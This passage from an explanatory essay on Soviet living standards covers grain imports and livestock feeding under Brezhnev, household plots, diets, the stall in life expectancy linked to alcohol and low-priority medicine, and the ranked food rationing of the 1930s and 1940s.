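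City families also went short of housing in economies that were not planned. Dougàs Chavarria (2022), in *Trialling… and erring*, compares housing in St Petersburg under the tsars, the Soviet Union and modern Russia, and concludes that none of them solved the shortage. In this account, Khrushchev did the most to relieve it.

Flats were also among the easier consumer goods to plan. They lasted for decades, and officials could count them and build millions to the same few designs. Planners who could supply flats might still have failed to supply fresh vegetables, which spoil if a delivery is late.

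## Why did a large farming country import grain?

The Soviet Union sowed more land than any other country. In the year to June 1963 it sold about 5 million tonnes of wheat and flour abroad and bought none. Twenty years later it was one of the world's largest grain importers. Its leaders had promised people more meat at fixed prices, and Soviet farms needed far too much feed to produce it. Low priority can't explain the imports, because by then the leaders were spending heavily on farming.

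### From squeezing farms to subsidising them

Stalin made agriculture help pay for industry. After collectivisation, farms had to deliver much of their produce to the state at very low prices, and collective farmers shared whatever income was left. Schroeder found that in 1950 their families still produced almost all their own food on household plots. Farm incomes averaged 56 percent of incomes in other work.

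Stalin's successors began to pay farms more, and from 1965 Brezhnev went much further. Agriculture's share of all investment rose from about a fifth in the early 1960s to more than a quarter in the late 1970s. By 1976 farm incomes had reached 88 percent of nonfarm incomes, or 82 percent if a tenth of the earnings from household plots went to people with other jobs. According to *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002), farming under Brezhnev began to receive net subsidies from the rest of the economy.

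Farms produced much more for a time. The figures below, in millions of tonnes a year, come from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Agriculture under Brezhnev*.

| Product | Average for 1959–65 | Average for 1971–77 | Change, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 128.1 | 189.6 | +48 |
| Meat | 9.2 | 14.0 | +52 |
| Milk | 63.9 | 88.8 | +39 |
| Vegetables | 16.5 | 23.3 | +41 |
| Potatoes | 82.7 | 88.2 | +7 |

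The country therefore began importing grain regularly while harvesting about 60 million tonnes more a year than before. But the growth did not last. Harrison calls the trend in farm output under Brezhnev dismal and, by the end of his rule, negative.

### Grain imports from 1963 to the 1980s

The first large purchases followed a crop failure in 1963. Over the next year the government imported 9 to 11 million tonnes of wheat and flour (estimates differ), more than half of it from Canada. During the famine of 1932–33, by contrast, Stalin's government had continued to export grain.

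After another poor harvest in 1972, Soviet leaders bought about 20 million tonnes of grain from the United States alone, for over $1 billion. World grain trade was then about 100 million tonnes a year. The leaders could have slaughtered animals to save feed, but they wanted meat production to keep rising.

A severe drought in 1975 forced the Soviet Union to import a record amount of grain, and it still had to cut its herds sharply. Meat output fell in 1976 and did not return to its earlier trend until 1978, according to the CIA's *Solving the Soviet Livestock Feed Dilemma* (1986).

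The leaders handled the next run of bad harvests differently. The 1979 crop of 179 million tonnes was 48 million below plan and 58 million below the previous year's record. The CIA's *USSR*, a paper on the American decision to restrict grain sales, reports that only record imports kept the herds at full size. From 1979 to 1982 the government kept its animals alive on smaller rations, which risked losing many of them to disease or a hard winter. It also imported about 900,000 tonnes of meat a year in 1980–82. The herds survived, and meat output reached a new high in 1983.

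By 1984 the Soviet Union needed large grain imports even when harvests were not especially bad. *Bad farming habits force Soviets to import grain* (The Press, September 1984) reported an American forecast that the country would import 43 million tonnes that year. It might have to buy as much as a quarter of all the wheat on the world market.

### More meat at 1962 prices

The extra grain went to livestock. The amount fed to animals more than doubled after 1965, when Brezhnev launched his first programme to improve diets, while the grain needed for food, seed and industry stayed fairly stable for two decades. Consumption of grain products fell from 149 kilograms per person in 1968 to 139 in 1979. By the mid-1980s, livestock ate about 55 percent of all the grain the country grew or imported. The CIA concluded that the leaders cared more about producing meat than about feeding the country from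 its own farms.

The government also kept meat cheap. State shop prices had not risen since 1962, when an increase led to unrest. Wages kept growing, and so did demand for meat and the cost of producing it. One Soviet economist estimated that in 1983 beef cost the state four times its retail price and pork twice. The state paid the difference, so its spending rose as farms produced more beef.

Meat subsidies grew from about 13 billion rubles in 1975 to 21 billion in 1984, more than the published defence budget, though that budget left out most military spending. Nintil, a blog that surveyed the evidence on Soviet diets, puts all food subsidies at 11 percent of national output, not far below most estimates of the share spent on defence.

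A ruble of food subsidy cost households less than a ruble spent on tanks, because much of it came back to them as cheaper food. The rest covered the high costs of inefficient farms. People who could find meat in state shops benefited most. The subsidy shows that the leaders were willing to spend a great deal on what people ate, but not that people got good value for the money.

### Paying for grain with oil

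Foreign farmers would not accept rubles, so the government needed dollars or other hard currency. It spent nearly $5 billion a year on imported grain and meat after 1975. Oil and gas were its main exports to the West and brought in more than half of its hard-currency earnings by the early 1980s. World oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1979–80, which made the imports much easier to afford.

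A country with plenty of oil and a short growing season can reasonably sell oil and buy grain. But doing so left Soviet meat supplies dependent on the price of oil, which fell by about half in 1986. Buying $5 billion of food takes the revenue from about 180 million barrels at $28 a barrel, and from twice as many at $14.

### The 1982 Food Programme

Brezhnev announced the Food Programme in 1982, a few months before he died, and his three successors kept it. It aimed to raise annual meat consumption to 70 kilograms per person by 1990. In the mid-1980s, consumption was about 60 kilograms. To meet this target, the government planned to supply more fertiliser, grow more hay and protein-rich feed, and improve storage and processing.

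In the programme's first year, farm output rose about 4 percent, its first increase since 1978, according to a US Department of Agriculture review (USDA 1983). The grain harvest recovered from about 160 million tonnes to 180 million. One better year after three bad ones is weak evidence that the programme was working, since the weather could have caused the improvement.

In January 1986 the CIA thought the government had a good chance of meeting the meat target unless the weather was bad. But even with average weather, it would need to import some 40 million tonnes of grain in 1990. More protein in the feed could reduce this to 30–35 million, and very good weather and more fertiliser could end the need for Western grain. In poor weather, the grain would cost about $8 billion, more than the CIA thought the country could afford. This assessment used information from before the fall in oil prices.

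### Why did the money achieve so little?

Soviet livestock took twice as long as American livestock to reach market weight and needed 1.5 to 2 times as much feed. The CIA blamed this mainly on a shortage of feed and too little protein in it. An animal that gets enough energy but too little protein grows slowly, so it needs more feed to stay alive until it reaches market weight.

By a rough calculation, the country imported about as much grain as its farms wasted through poor feeding. With a harvest of 180 million tonnes, imports of 40 million, and 55 percent of the total going to livestock, animals would eat about 120 million tonnes. If they needed 1.5 times as much feed as American animals, a third of that, or 40 million tonnes, was extra. Better feeding would not have saved all of it, because a balanced diet needs soybeans or other protein feed, and the country was short of those too. In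 1979–83 it imported over 7 million tonnes of soybeans and almost 3 million of soybean meal.

Soviet specialists made the problem worse by trying to copy American feeding. Grain and other concentrated feeds made up about 34 percent of Soviet livestock feed, close to the American share. But Soviet herds included a larger share of cattle, which can live largely on grass, hay and silage, while American farmers kept more poultry, which need mostly concentrates. The CIA calculated that if each kind of Soviet animal had eaten an American diet, concentrates would have made up only 25 percent of the total. In the 1970s the grain fed to beef cattle rose by 35 percent, but beef production rose by only 22 percent. Correcting this mistake would have benefited the leaders even if they had wanted just as much meat.

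A farmer in a market economy could buy more soybean meal when it became cheap relative to grain, but a Soviet farm often had to use whatever feed arrived. Soviet experts said that large specialised livestock units used feed up to 50 percent more efficiently, but the CIA found that shortages of important feed supplements on other farms largely cancelled this gain.

Officials also told farms what to grow. Under Khrushchev they promoted maize as animal feed, even in places where it could not ripen. According to *Soviet Agriculture under Brezhnev*, farms had to plant it whether or not they had the workers, machines and seed, and statisticians counted unripe maize as ripe grain until 1965. Party secretaries treated clover almost as a forbidden crop, though it feeds livestock and improves the soil. Officials dropped the worst of these campaigns after Khrushchev fell, but pressure to grow feed grain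 continued. In 1984 *The Press* described a conflict between growing more feed grain and letting exhausted soil recover.

Collective farm workers had little to gain from a better harvest. Farms often paid tractor drivers by the area they ploughed, so a driver earned more by working fast than by ploughing well. If the crop was thin months later, nobody could tell whose work had caused it. From 1966 collective farmers received a guaranteed wage, which made them less poor but did not reward careful work. A farm manager who produced more could expect a higher target the next year. Harrison thought agriculture had come to respond to the planning system much as other sectors did, and just as badly.

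The country also lost a lot of food after the harvest. Government experts cited by Nintil estimated that ending waste in production, storage and distribution would have increased supplies of grain by 25 percent, fruit and vegetables by 40 percent, and meat products by 15 percent. A quarter of a 180-million-tonne harvest is 45 million tonnes, again about as much as the country was importing. No country eliminates all such losses, but halving them would have saved about half as much grain as the country imported.

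Some of the waste came from the leaders' ranking of sectors. Farms needed roads, cold stores and railcars, but railcar production had lost factory space and workers to tank production. Investment in farms did not help much if the crop rotted on the way to the city. Gorbachev recognised this in the mid-1980s when he called for better transport and storage as well as more farm output.

A shortage of protein feed could reduce the milk available to people. The Soviet Union produced more milk than any other country, but its people consumed only about 60 percent of it, compared with around 90 percent in the United States. Farms fed another 36 percent to animals, probably in part because they lacked other protein feed. By one estimate, the milk fed to animals or wasted contained more protein than half the meat that Soviet citizens ate.

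### Were household plots more productive?

Most rural families had a plot, usually of less than half a hectare, where they grew vegetables and often kept a cow, a pig or some hens. The table shows the plots' share of the country's output in the mid-1970s, from official Soviet statistics, and how much of their food collective-farm families got from the plots in the late 1970s, from Schroeder. The output shares for meat, milk and eggs are approximate.

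| Product | Plots' share of national output, percent | Share of collective-farm families' needs, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 59 | 95 |
| Vegetables | just over 25 | 75 |
| Meat | about 30 | 70 |
| Milk | about 30 | 82 |
| Eggs | about 33 | 97 |

Private plots grew almost no grain, but they produced about a quarter of all farm output by value on only about 3 percent of the sown land. Critics of collective farming have often used these figures to make a misleading comparison, in which each hectare of the plots appears to have produced about 11 times as much as a hectare elsewhere.

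Families with household plots could have grown their 59 percent share of Soviet potatoes with only average yields, by planting potatoes on about 70 percent of their land. Farms and plots together grew about 88 million tonnes a year in the 1970s, at an average of 11.4 tonnes per hectare, so potatoes occupied about 7.7 million hectares. Fifty-nine percent of that area is about 4.6 million hectares, and household plots had about 6.5 million of the roughly 218 million hectares sown in the country. A hectare of potatoes or vegetables is worth much more than a hectare of wheat, whoever grows it, and also takes much more work.

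The figures for meat and milk are harder to interpret because the plots did not grow most of the feed. A family's cow might graze on the collective farm's pasture in summer and eat the farm's hay in winter. Statisticians credited all the milk to the household but counted the land that fed the cow as the farm's. Some families also fed their animals subsidized bread from state shops, which made their plots look more productive than they were.

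Families still had a better reason to work hard on their plots than in the collective fields, since they could eat or sell whatever they grew. Prices at the collective-farm markets in towns were usually at least double those in state shops, according to The Wilson Quarterly. Birman put meat prices at one and a half to two times those in state shops and noted that the quality was better.

Schroeder estimated that plots provided 23 percent of the average rural resident's income, most of it as food. When the state moved farm workers into blocks of flats, away from their plots, the workers became less willing to keep animals and grow vegetables. This suggests that convenience and control over their own land mattered. But dividing the wheat fields into small plots would not have multiplied the grain harvest by 11. Better rewards might also have raised output on the large farms, though the figures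 for plots do not show by how much.

### What did people eat?

Soviet citizens ate much more starch and much less meat than Americans. In 1976 the average Soviet citizen ate 119 kilograms of potatoes, over twice the American amount. Official Soviet meat consumption in 1979 was 58 kilograms per person, but this included offal and slaughter fat. The CIA subtracted about 18 percent to match Western definitions, which leaves about 48 kilograms. Americans ate almost as much beef alone, 46.9 kilograms in 1980, as well as large amounts of pork and chicken.

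Collective-farm families ate worse than other families. Schroeder's figures for 1968, the latest available by type of family, show the difference in kilograms per person.

| Food | Workers' and employees' families | Collective-farm families |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 51 | 37 |
| Vegetables | 83 | 65 |
| Potatoes | 125 | 151 |
| Grain products | 142 | 172 |

She thought rural and urban people probably ate about the same number of calories. Estimates differ on whether Soviet citizens as a whole ate as many calories as Americans. Figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) imply that they ate more for most of the period after 1960. The economist Vladimir Treml rejected the FAO's figure of 3,400 calories a day for 1975–77 as too high and estimated 2,900–3,100 for 1970 and 3,000–3,300 for 1981. Birman gave 3,330 for 1976, slightly below his figure of 3,380 for Americans.

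Much of the disagreement is about how to convert kilograms of food into calories. The Soviet statistical agency's conversion rates were 15–20 percent lower than the FAO's, so food that the FAO counts as 3,400 calories would come to only about 2,700–2,900 at Soviet rates. That gap is far larger than the 50 calories between Birman's Soviet and American figures, so we can't tell from these data which country's people ate more. Nintil decided that the FAO was wrong, mainly because most specialists had reached lower estimates. The FAO itself warned against confidence in any figure. Some sources also measure the food supplied to the country rather than what people ate, and Soviet food losses before consumption were unusually high.

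Even the lower estimates suggest that most people had enough calories, which fits the good growth of Soviet children after the war. But they had less choice of food, and its quality was worse. The CIA's consumption study valued the Soviet diet at 49 percent of the American one, although the calories were nearly equal. Birman thought this was too generous. He halved the estimate for meat because he judged average American meat to be about twice as good, but he admitted the right reduction might be 40 or 60 percent.

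A survey of Soviet emigrants found that most had eaten meat daily, though most also complained of shortages. These emigrants may not have been typical, and many could buy at the markets. Poorer emigrants in another survey had spent over 60 percent of their income on food, and 60 percent of them had bought no fruit in winter. National averages also hid large regional differences. In the late 1970s, people in Estonia ate about 80 kilograms of meat each a year, and people in Uzbekistan ate 31. In 1988 it emerged that officials had been inflating the national meat figures, and that meat consumption among the poorest had fallen by over 30 percent since 1970.

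## Why did life expectancy stop rising?

Soviet life expectancy more than doubled between the 1890s and the early 1960s, when it reached the American level. Men then began to die younger and women's life expectancy stopped rising, although the country was at peace, most people had enough calories and the number of doctors kept growing. Heavy drinking explains much of the decline among men, but the low priority of medicine probably mattered more in keeping both sexes from making further gains.

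### Gains until the 1960s

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live if death rates at every age stayed at that year's levels. Nick Eberstadt, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1981, put it at perhaps 30 years in 1897, about 44 when Stalin took full power, 62 when he died and 68.7 in the late 1950s. The early figures are rough, and they don't cover the years of famine and war in between. According to PRB, an American population research organisation, Soviet life expectancy had caught up with that of the United States by the early 1960s.

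Life expectancy had risen partly because fewer babies died. *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989), a Soviet medical article, gives 269 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 1913, 163 in 1938 and 86 in 1946.

The next table shows what followed, using figures from the economist Christopher Davis's *The Influence of Initial Conditions on the Features and Problems* (2001), on Russia's health sector. Alcohol is in litres of pure alcohol per adult.

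| Year | Life expectancy, both sexes | Life expectancy, men | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 27.4 | 10.6 |
| 1970 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| 1975 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 30.6 | 13.8 |
| 1980 | 67.7 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 14.7 |
| 1985 | 68.4 | 63.3 | 26.0 | 12.1 |
| 1990 | 69.3 | 64.3 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| 1991 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 22.3 | 10.8 |

Men did even worse in Russia than in the Soviet Union as a whole. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* (Timonin, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) reports that Russian men's life expectancy fell from 64.4 years in 1965 to 61.7 in 1984. Women's life expectancy hardly changed over the same period. The paper has it rising from 73.0 to 73.8 years, while another study by some of the same researchers has it falling by 0.4 years. Life expectancy was rising in the United States, and according to Brainerd, by 1980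 Russian men were almost 8.5 years behind American men and Russian women 4.3 years behind American women.

East Germany also had a planned economy, but it kept improving for longer.

| Life expectancy, both sexes | 1960 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 68.4 | 68.8 | +0.4 |
| East Germany | 68.3 | 72.6 | +4.3 |
| West Germany | 69.6 | 71.3 | +1.7 |

The Soviet figure for 1975 is Davis's. The others come from a letter the sociologist Albert Szymanski sent to The New York Review of Books disputing Eberstadt's article. Eberstadt replied that, according to official German yearbooks, life expectancy was about three months longer for West German men than for East German men, and more than a year longer for West German women than for East German women. If those figures are right, East Germans gained only about two years between 1960 and 1975, still far more than Soviet citizens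 did.

Szymanski gave Soviet life expectancy in 1975 as 70.4 years and saw no general crisis. According to Eberstadt, that figure was a projection that assumed life expectancy always rises in industrial countries. Eberstadt estimated that life expectancy in about 1980 was 62 years for men and under 68 for the whole population, which is very close to the figures in Davis's table.

### Men in their forties

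Death rates rose most among working-age men. Brainerd found in the Soviet archives that the death rate of Russian men aged 40–44 rose by nearly 50 percent between 1959 and 1979, while death rates for women fell at most ages. In Moscow, the rate for men of this age rose by more than 60 percent. Moscow had registered deaths reliably for decades, so better record-keeping can't explain the increase there. The pattern was similar in the other European republics.

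A team of Russian and French demographers later reconstructed the cause-of-death records. Brainerd reports that they traced the fall in men's life expectancy in the 1970s to heart and circulatory disease and to violent deaths, especially murder, accidental poisoning and alcoholism. Deaths from these causes were falling in developed countries at the time. However, the number of deaths from each cause is less certain than the total. A pathologist argues in *Alcohol Consumption by Russian Workers Before and During the Economical Reforms* that doctors who were unsure of the cause of death often wrote "ischemic heart disease" on the certificate.

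Some demographers blamed lasting damage to the generations that lived through the Second World War. *Patterns of Cohort Mortality in the Soviet Population* lists this as one of three explanations, along with worsening health conditions and better data. But war service can't explain why men aged 40–44 died at a higher rate in 1979 than in 1959. Many of the men in the 1959 group, born in 1915–19, had fought in the war, while those in the 1979 group, born in 1935–39, were children at the time. Hunger in childhood might have contributed to the later group's higher death rate.

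### Did more babies die in the 1970s?

The decline drew wide attention in the West after *Rising infant mortality in the U.S.S.R. in the 1970's* (Davis and Feshbach, 1980) showed from Soviet publications that reported infant mortality had risen by more than a third in the early 1970s. Davis later gave the rates as 22.9 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 and 31.1 in 1976. The Soviet government stopped publishing such figures in the mid-1970s and resumed only in 1986.

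While no official figures were available, Western estimates of Soviet infant mortality were high. Eberstadt reported Feshbach's view that the true rate might be as high as 40 deaths per 1,000 births. The official rate for 1980 was later put at 27.3, but Soviet statisticians left out very premature and very small babies who died within a week. The demographers Anderson and Silver estimated that counting them would raise the rate by 22 to 25 percent, which gives 33 or 34 for 1980.

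Anderson and Silver also argued, in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union*, that the evidence for a real increase in infant mortality was weak, because better registration could have raised the reported rate. For example, if 30 of every 1,000 babies died and officials recorded every birth but only 80 percent of the deaths, the reported rate would be 24 per 1,000. If officials later recorded 95 percent of the deaths, the reported rate would rise to 28.5, even though the true rate was still 30.

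The regional figures largely support this argument. Russia's infant mortality rate rose only from 23.0 to 23.7 between 1970 and 1975, while the rate for the whole Soviet Union rose from 24.4 to 30.6. Szymanski's letter places most of the increase in Central Asia, where the estimated rate rose from 34 to 46. In June 1981 Alexander Smirnov, a Gosplan official, also attributed the increase to better statistics there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality*. In the same statement he became the first official to admit publicly that life expectancy had fallen.

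Better registration probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. Brainerd found that infant mortality rose by 14 percent in Moscow between 1971 and 1975, and by nearly 60 percent in Khabarovsk, in the Far East. Birth weights stopped rising at about the same time.

Szymanski attributed the real part of the increase in infant mortality to side effects of progress. More mothers were working in towns, more babies were in day care, where infections spread easily, and fewer were breastfed. Influenza epidemics also struck every year from 1971 to 1976. Eberstadt wrote that Soviet experts had known about contaminated infant formula for several years and nobody had fixed it. If he was right, neglect caused some of these deaths.

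### How much did alcohol matter?

According to Davis's figures, alcohol consumption rose by almost 40 percent between 1965 and 1980. Vladimir Treml's estimate of consumption, which Ellison and colleagues report, was higher than Davis's, at over 17 litres of pure alcohol per person a year. Treml also estimated that acute alcohol poisoning killed more than 50,000 people in 1978.

Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues (2020), in *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017*, tried to measure the wider effect of drinking. Official consumption figures missed home-made spirits, so they used the death rate from alcohol poisoning as a sign of how common dangerous drinking was. These deaths were less than 2 percent of the total, too few to change life expectancy much by themselves. The researchers then fitted this equation to yearly changes:

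change in life expectancy = *a* + *b* × change in the alcohol poisoning death rate

Here *b* measures how much life expectancy changed with drinking, and *a* is any steady trend unrelated to drinking. For men in 1965–84, *b* was −0.094, so ten more poisoning deaths per 100,000 men went with about 0.9 years' lower life expectancy. Over the whole period, the change in drinking predicts about 1.7 of the 2.7 years that Russian men lost. It also predicts a loss of 1.8 years for women, who lost only 0.4, so something else must have been lengthening women's lives.

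This is a correlation, and a third factor such as stress could have led men both to drink and to die of other causes. A sudden change in the supply of alcohol provides a better test.

### The campaign against drinking, 1985–88

Earlier Soviet leaders had tried to restrict alcohol without much effect on deaths. A 1972 decree raised prices and limited sales to between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., according to *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia*. Gorbachev went further in 1985, two months after becoming leader. *Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality* describes how his government cut production, closed shops that sold alcohol, banned drinking at work and raised prices by 25 percent in the first year.

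Alcohol consumption fell from 14.2 litres per person in 1984 to 10.7 in 1987, even after allowing for moonshine, according to *The association between alcohol use, alcohol use disorders and tuberculosis (TB)*. Men's age-adjusted death rate from circulatory disease fell by 9 percent. Soviet life expectancy rose from 68.4 years in 1985 to 69.8 in 1987. Timonin and colleagues report that life expectancy for Russian men returned to its mid-1960s level within a few years. Such a fast recovery from a two-decade decline is strong evidence that drinking caused much of it. Damage from wartime hunger would not have disappeared so quickly.

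*Contribution of alcohol in accident related mortality in Belarus* compares accident victims who had alcohol in their blood with those who did not. Deaths in the first group fell by 37.9 percent during the anti-alcohol campaign, while deaths in the second hardly changed. The new hopes of the Gorbachev years might also have improved people's health, but a general improvement in mood should have reduced deaths in both groups.

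The improvement did not last, because the government gradually abandoned the campaign. By 1993 consumption was back to 14.5 litres, and in 1994 Russian men's life expectancy fell to 57.4 years. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and many people had lost jobs and savings, so the return of cheap alcohol was only one of the causes.

Drinking was also partly connected to the state's priorities. Alcohol was one of the few consumer goods that shops almost always had, which Treml attributed to the government's reliance on the revenue. Eberstadt noted that alcohol taxes could have paid for all of the state's health and education spending. Shortages of other goods may also have encouraged drinking, since Collier's model suggests that when people could not spend their money on food and housing, they spent some of it on drink. If so, neglecting other consumer goods may have indirectly shortened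 some lives.

### Smoking, work and pollution

There is less evidence on the other suspected causes. Cigarette smoking increased, and Brainerd thought it probably contributed to men's deaths, along with fatty food and a lack of fruit and vegetables, but she could not find the regional data to test this. Smoking and poor diet cause harm mostly through heart disease and cancer, over many years, so they fit the slow decline before 1985 better than the rapid recovery after it.

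Accidents caused as much as a fifth of the increase in death rates for men in their late thirties, according to an estimate by Davis and Feshbach that Eberstadt cites. Unsafe machinery was partly to blame for the accidents, but the Belarus figures suggest many victims had been drinking.

Pollution was bad in some cities. An underground book by "Boris Komarov", supposedly based on secret data, claimed that birth defects were rising by 5 to 6 percent a year, but Eberstadt called this uncorroborated. Dirty air and water also affect both sexes, so pollution doesn't easily explain why men did so much worse.

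### Medicine on a small budget

Davis describes health care as a low priority both when planners wrote the plan and when they carried it out. Official doctrine placed it in the "non-productive sphere", which used up national income instead of creating it. After planners corrected an inconsistent plan, health institutions often could no longer meet their original targets. Several ministries and agencies ran different parts of the system, and no body like the VPK coordinated them or protected their supplies.

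A low priority did not mean that spending fell, however, as Davis's figures show.

| Soviet health care | 1965 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors per 1,000 people | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Real health spending (1970 = 100) | 67 | 192 |
| Health as percent of state budget | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Health as percent of GDP | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Medical wages as percent of average wage | 82 | 70 |

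Eberstadt argued that the leaders had deliberately economised on medicine to protect investment and the armed forces, because people would notice this less than a shortage of food or shoes. He cited an estimate that health's share of GNP fell from 9.8 percent in 1955 to 7.5 percent in 1977. In Davis's figures, the share is much lower but steady from 1965. This suggests that the leaders let health spending grow with the economy but did not raise its share as the population aged and more people developed heart disease and cancer.

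Much of the extra money went into more beds and doctors. This had worked well against infections, which a health service can control with standard measures on a large scale. Reported measles cases fell from 927 per 100,000 people in 1965 to 135 in 1980. Treating heart disease requires better equipment and drugs, and Soviet industry did not make enough of either. Many hospitals lacked basic amenities. In 1995, after several more years of very low investment, 19 percent of Russian hospitals still had no running water.

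Hospitals also wasted beds. Ellison and colleagues describe rules that required a stay of nine days for a birth and ten for an appendectomy, even if the patient was well enough to leave sooner. Soviet studies estimated that people did not see a doctor for a third of illnesses in cities and two-thirds in the countryside. Treatment was officially free, but travel, queues and informal payments kept patients away.

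### How much can we blame on the leaders' priorities?

Most men and women depended on the same ordinary clinics, so poor medicine can't be the main reason men's life expectancy fell while women's did not. It better explains why women's life expectancy stopped rising. In 1980, life expectancy was 4.3 years lower for Russian women than for American women, and 8.5 years lower for Russian men than for American men. If everything that affected both sexes equally, including medicine, shortened Russian men's lives by the same 4.3 years, it would account for about half of the men's gap. The other half would come from things that harmed men more, above all drinking. Medicine alone must account for less than 4.3 years, because women also drank and had poor diets.

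Low consumption was probably not the main cause either. Timonin and colleagues note that life expectancy also stagnated or fell in Central Europe, though less severely, and people in much of that region lived better than Soviet citizens. East Germany's progress suggests that life expectancy could rise under a planned economy.

Russia's later recovery gives some idea of how many years of life better health care might have added in the Soviet period. Using a model, Danilova and colleagues estimate that between 2003 and 2017, life expectancy rose by 5.4 years for men and 3.8 for women for reasons other than reduced drinking. They attribute these gains partly to modern heart treatment and better control of smoking and blood pressure. Some of these treatments did not exist in the 1970s, so giving medicine a higher priority then would probably have added fewer years.

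## Which people were supplied first?

The state supplied the armed forces and heavy industry before households, and some households before others. What a family could buy depended on where it lived and what jobs its members did. This ranking of households was most explicit between 1931 and 1935, when the government rationed food in towns across the country.

### Rations by city and job, 1931–35

Bread rationing began in Odessa and other Ukrainian cities and reached Moscow in March 1929. Sugar, meat, butter and tea followed. Brigadina (2014), in *«Жить стало лучше, жить стало веселей»* (Stalin's remark that life had become better and more joyous), bases its account of the system largely on the historian Elena Osokina's research. At first local authorities set their own rations, which they often could not supply. In May 1930 officials in Kiev told Anastas Mikoyan, the commissar for food supply,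 that they had issued no meat for more than a week and had only enough flour and grain for another four or five days. According to Osokina (2020), in *A hierarchy of consumption*, the government responded to such shortages by choosing to feed only part of the population.

From 1931 the central government put towns and enterprises on four lists, called special, first, second and third. The top two lists covered the leading industrial enterprises of Moscow, Leningrad, Baku, the Donbass coalfield, the Urals and a few other regions. Workers there had first claim on central supplies. For the second and third lists, the government provided only bread, sugar, cereals and fish, and local authorities had to find the rest. In the spring of 1932 it stopped guaranteeing even the bread.

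Within each place, officials ranked people by occupation.

| Group | Who belonged to it |
|---|---|
| Industrial workers | Workers in factories, transport and communications; engineers in production; army, navy and secret police officers; policemen |
| Other workers | Workers outside industry, craftsmen, and students and teachers at industrial colleges |
| Employees | Office staff, freelance professionals, and the families of workers and office staff |
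| Children | Everyone under 14 |

From 1931, doctors and teachers in towns were supposed to get the same rations as local industrial workers. Children did worse. Marinenko, in *«Все лучшее детям»* ("All the best for children"), finds that children in Siberia got what was left after other needs were met, and were often half-starved.

Some townspeople got no ration card, including people who had lost the right to vote, private traders and brokers, and anyone who had left such an occupation within the past year. Their children could still get cards. Brigadina notes that the state also used its control of food to punish people with hunger.

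Peasants were mostly outside the state supply system. Osokina (1998), in *Une hiérarchie de la pauvreté*, writes that the state condemned the rural population to starvation while most townspeople, including workers in new industries, were constantly undernourished. According to Pianciola (2018), the famine of the early 1930s killed one in three Kazakhs, mainly because Stalin's government was incompetent and dogmatic in forcing nomads into a modern economy.

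### What a high ranking was worth

The monthly meat rations for 1932 show how the ranking worked near the top. Government House was a Moscow apartment block for senior officials.

| Who | Kilograms of meat a month |
|---|---|
| Residents of Government House | 4 |
| Fishing crews in season | 4 |
| Donbass miners and oil drillers | 3 |
| Other industrial workers | 2 |

Fishermen were allowed as much meat as ministers, but the residents of Government House could also buy 8 kilograms of fish, 4 of sausage and 1 of caviar each month, and unlimited poultry, fruit, vegetables and dairy produce.

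Rations were valuable because they let people buy food at low prices. In 1932 a kilogram of meat cost 2 rubles in an ordinary Moscow shop and 10 or 11 rubles at the market. A monthly ration of 4 kilograms therefore saved its holder 32 to 36 rubles, and a ration of 2 kilograms saved half as much. But the holder saved nothing if the shop had no meat. Moscow was among the best-supplied cities, yet in 1933 the average worker's family there ate almost no fats and only about a fifth as much meat and fish as was normal around 1900.

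### Why did steelworkers eat before clerks?

In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, Gregory and Harrison (2005) explain how unequal rations could have helped Stalin invest more. Low consumption left more for building factories, but hungry workers came late, worked slowly or went on strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 workers each need 10 units of food to work properly, but the state has only 700 units. With equal rations, everyone gets 7 and works badly. If the 50 workers in priority industries get 10 each, they can work properly, while the other 50 get 4 each.

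Historians disagree about whether Stalin thought this way. As Gregory and Harrison summarise the debate, Osokina believes he introduced unequal rations to drive down consumption. The historian Julie Hessler believes he preferred ordinary trade to rationing, but that repeated crises prevented it. Gregory thinks Stalin used rations to save resources for investment without losing the effort of the workers he most needed.

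Gregory's view fits Stalin's behaviour fairly well. When labour productivity fell in a city, Stalin took it as a sign that workers there were short of supplies, and he sometimes ordered more consumer goods for them. But rations depended on a person's job and workplace, so a lazy steelworker could get as much as a hard-working one. Rations may therefore have done more to draw people into priority industries and keep them there than to make them work harder.

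The government abolished bread rationing in January 1935 and rationing of other foods that October, but a similar ranking returned during the war. In February 1942 the government created a new top category for workers in important war industries. This category also included scientists and technicians, according to *End of Rationing* from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. A telegram from the U.S. State Department's archives gives the daily bread rations for that month.

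| Category | Grams of bread a day |
|---|---|
| Defence industry workers | 800 |
| Other manual workers | 600 |
| Office workers | 500 |
| Adult dependants | 400 |
| Children under 12 | 400 |

### Officials' shops, flats and dachas

Officials had their own network of closed distribution, meaning shops, canteens and services open only to a listed group. Officials in the central party and government offices formally had the same rank as industrial workers, but their monthly ration at the end of 1931 included 2 kilograms of meat, 3 of sausage, 5 of fish, half a kilogram of caviar and 30 litres of milk. The shops for government leaders offered one and a half to two times as much. Officials could also eat at special canteens, and in the Moscow region in 1931 those for leading officials allowed 4.5 kilograms of meat per person a month.

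In November 1917 Lenin limited ministers to one room per family member. By the 1930s senior officials got one room per person plus a study and a dining or living room, while the average Muscovite had about 5.5 square metres of living space in 1930. In 1934 more than 300 people worked at Government House, including 137 door guards, 40 yard-keepers and six floor polishers. The state usually paid for such staff, and the rent was nominal.

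High-ranking families could also use a dacha, or country house, for the summer at little cost. Many dachas stood in fenced settlements with their own shops, canteen and cinema. Because the state owned the flats and the dachas, an official who lost his post could lose both.

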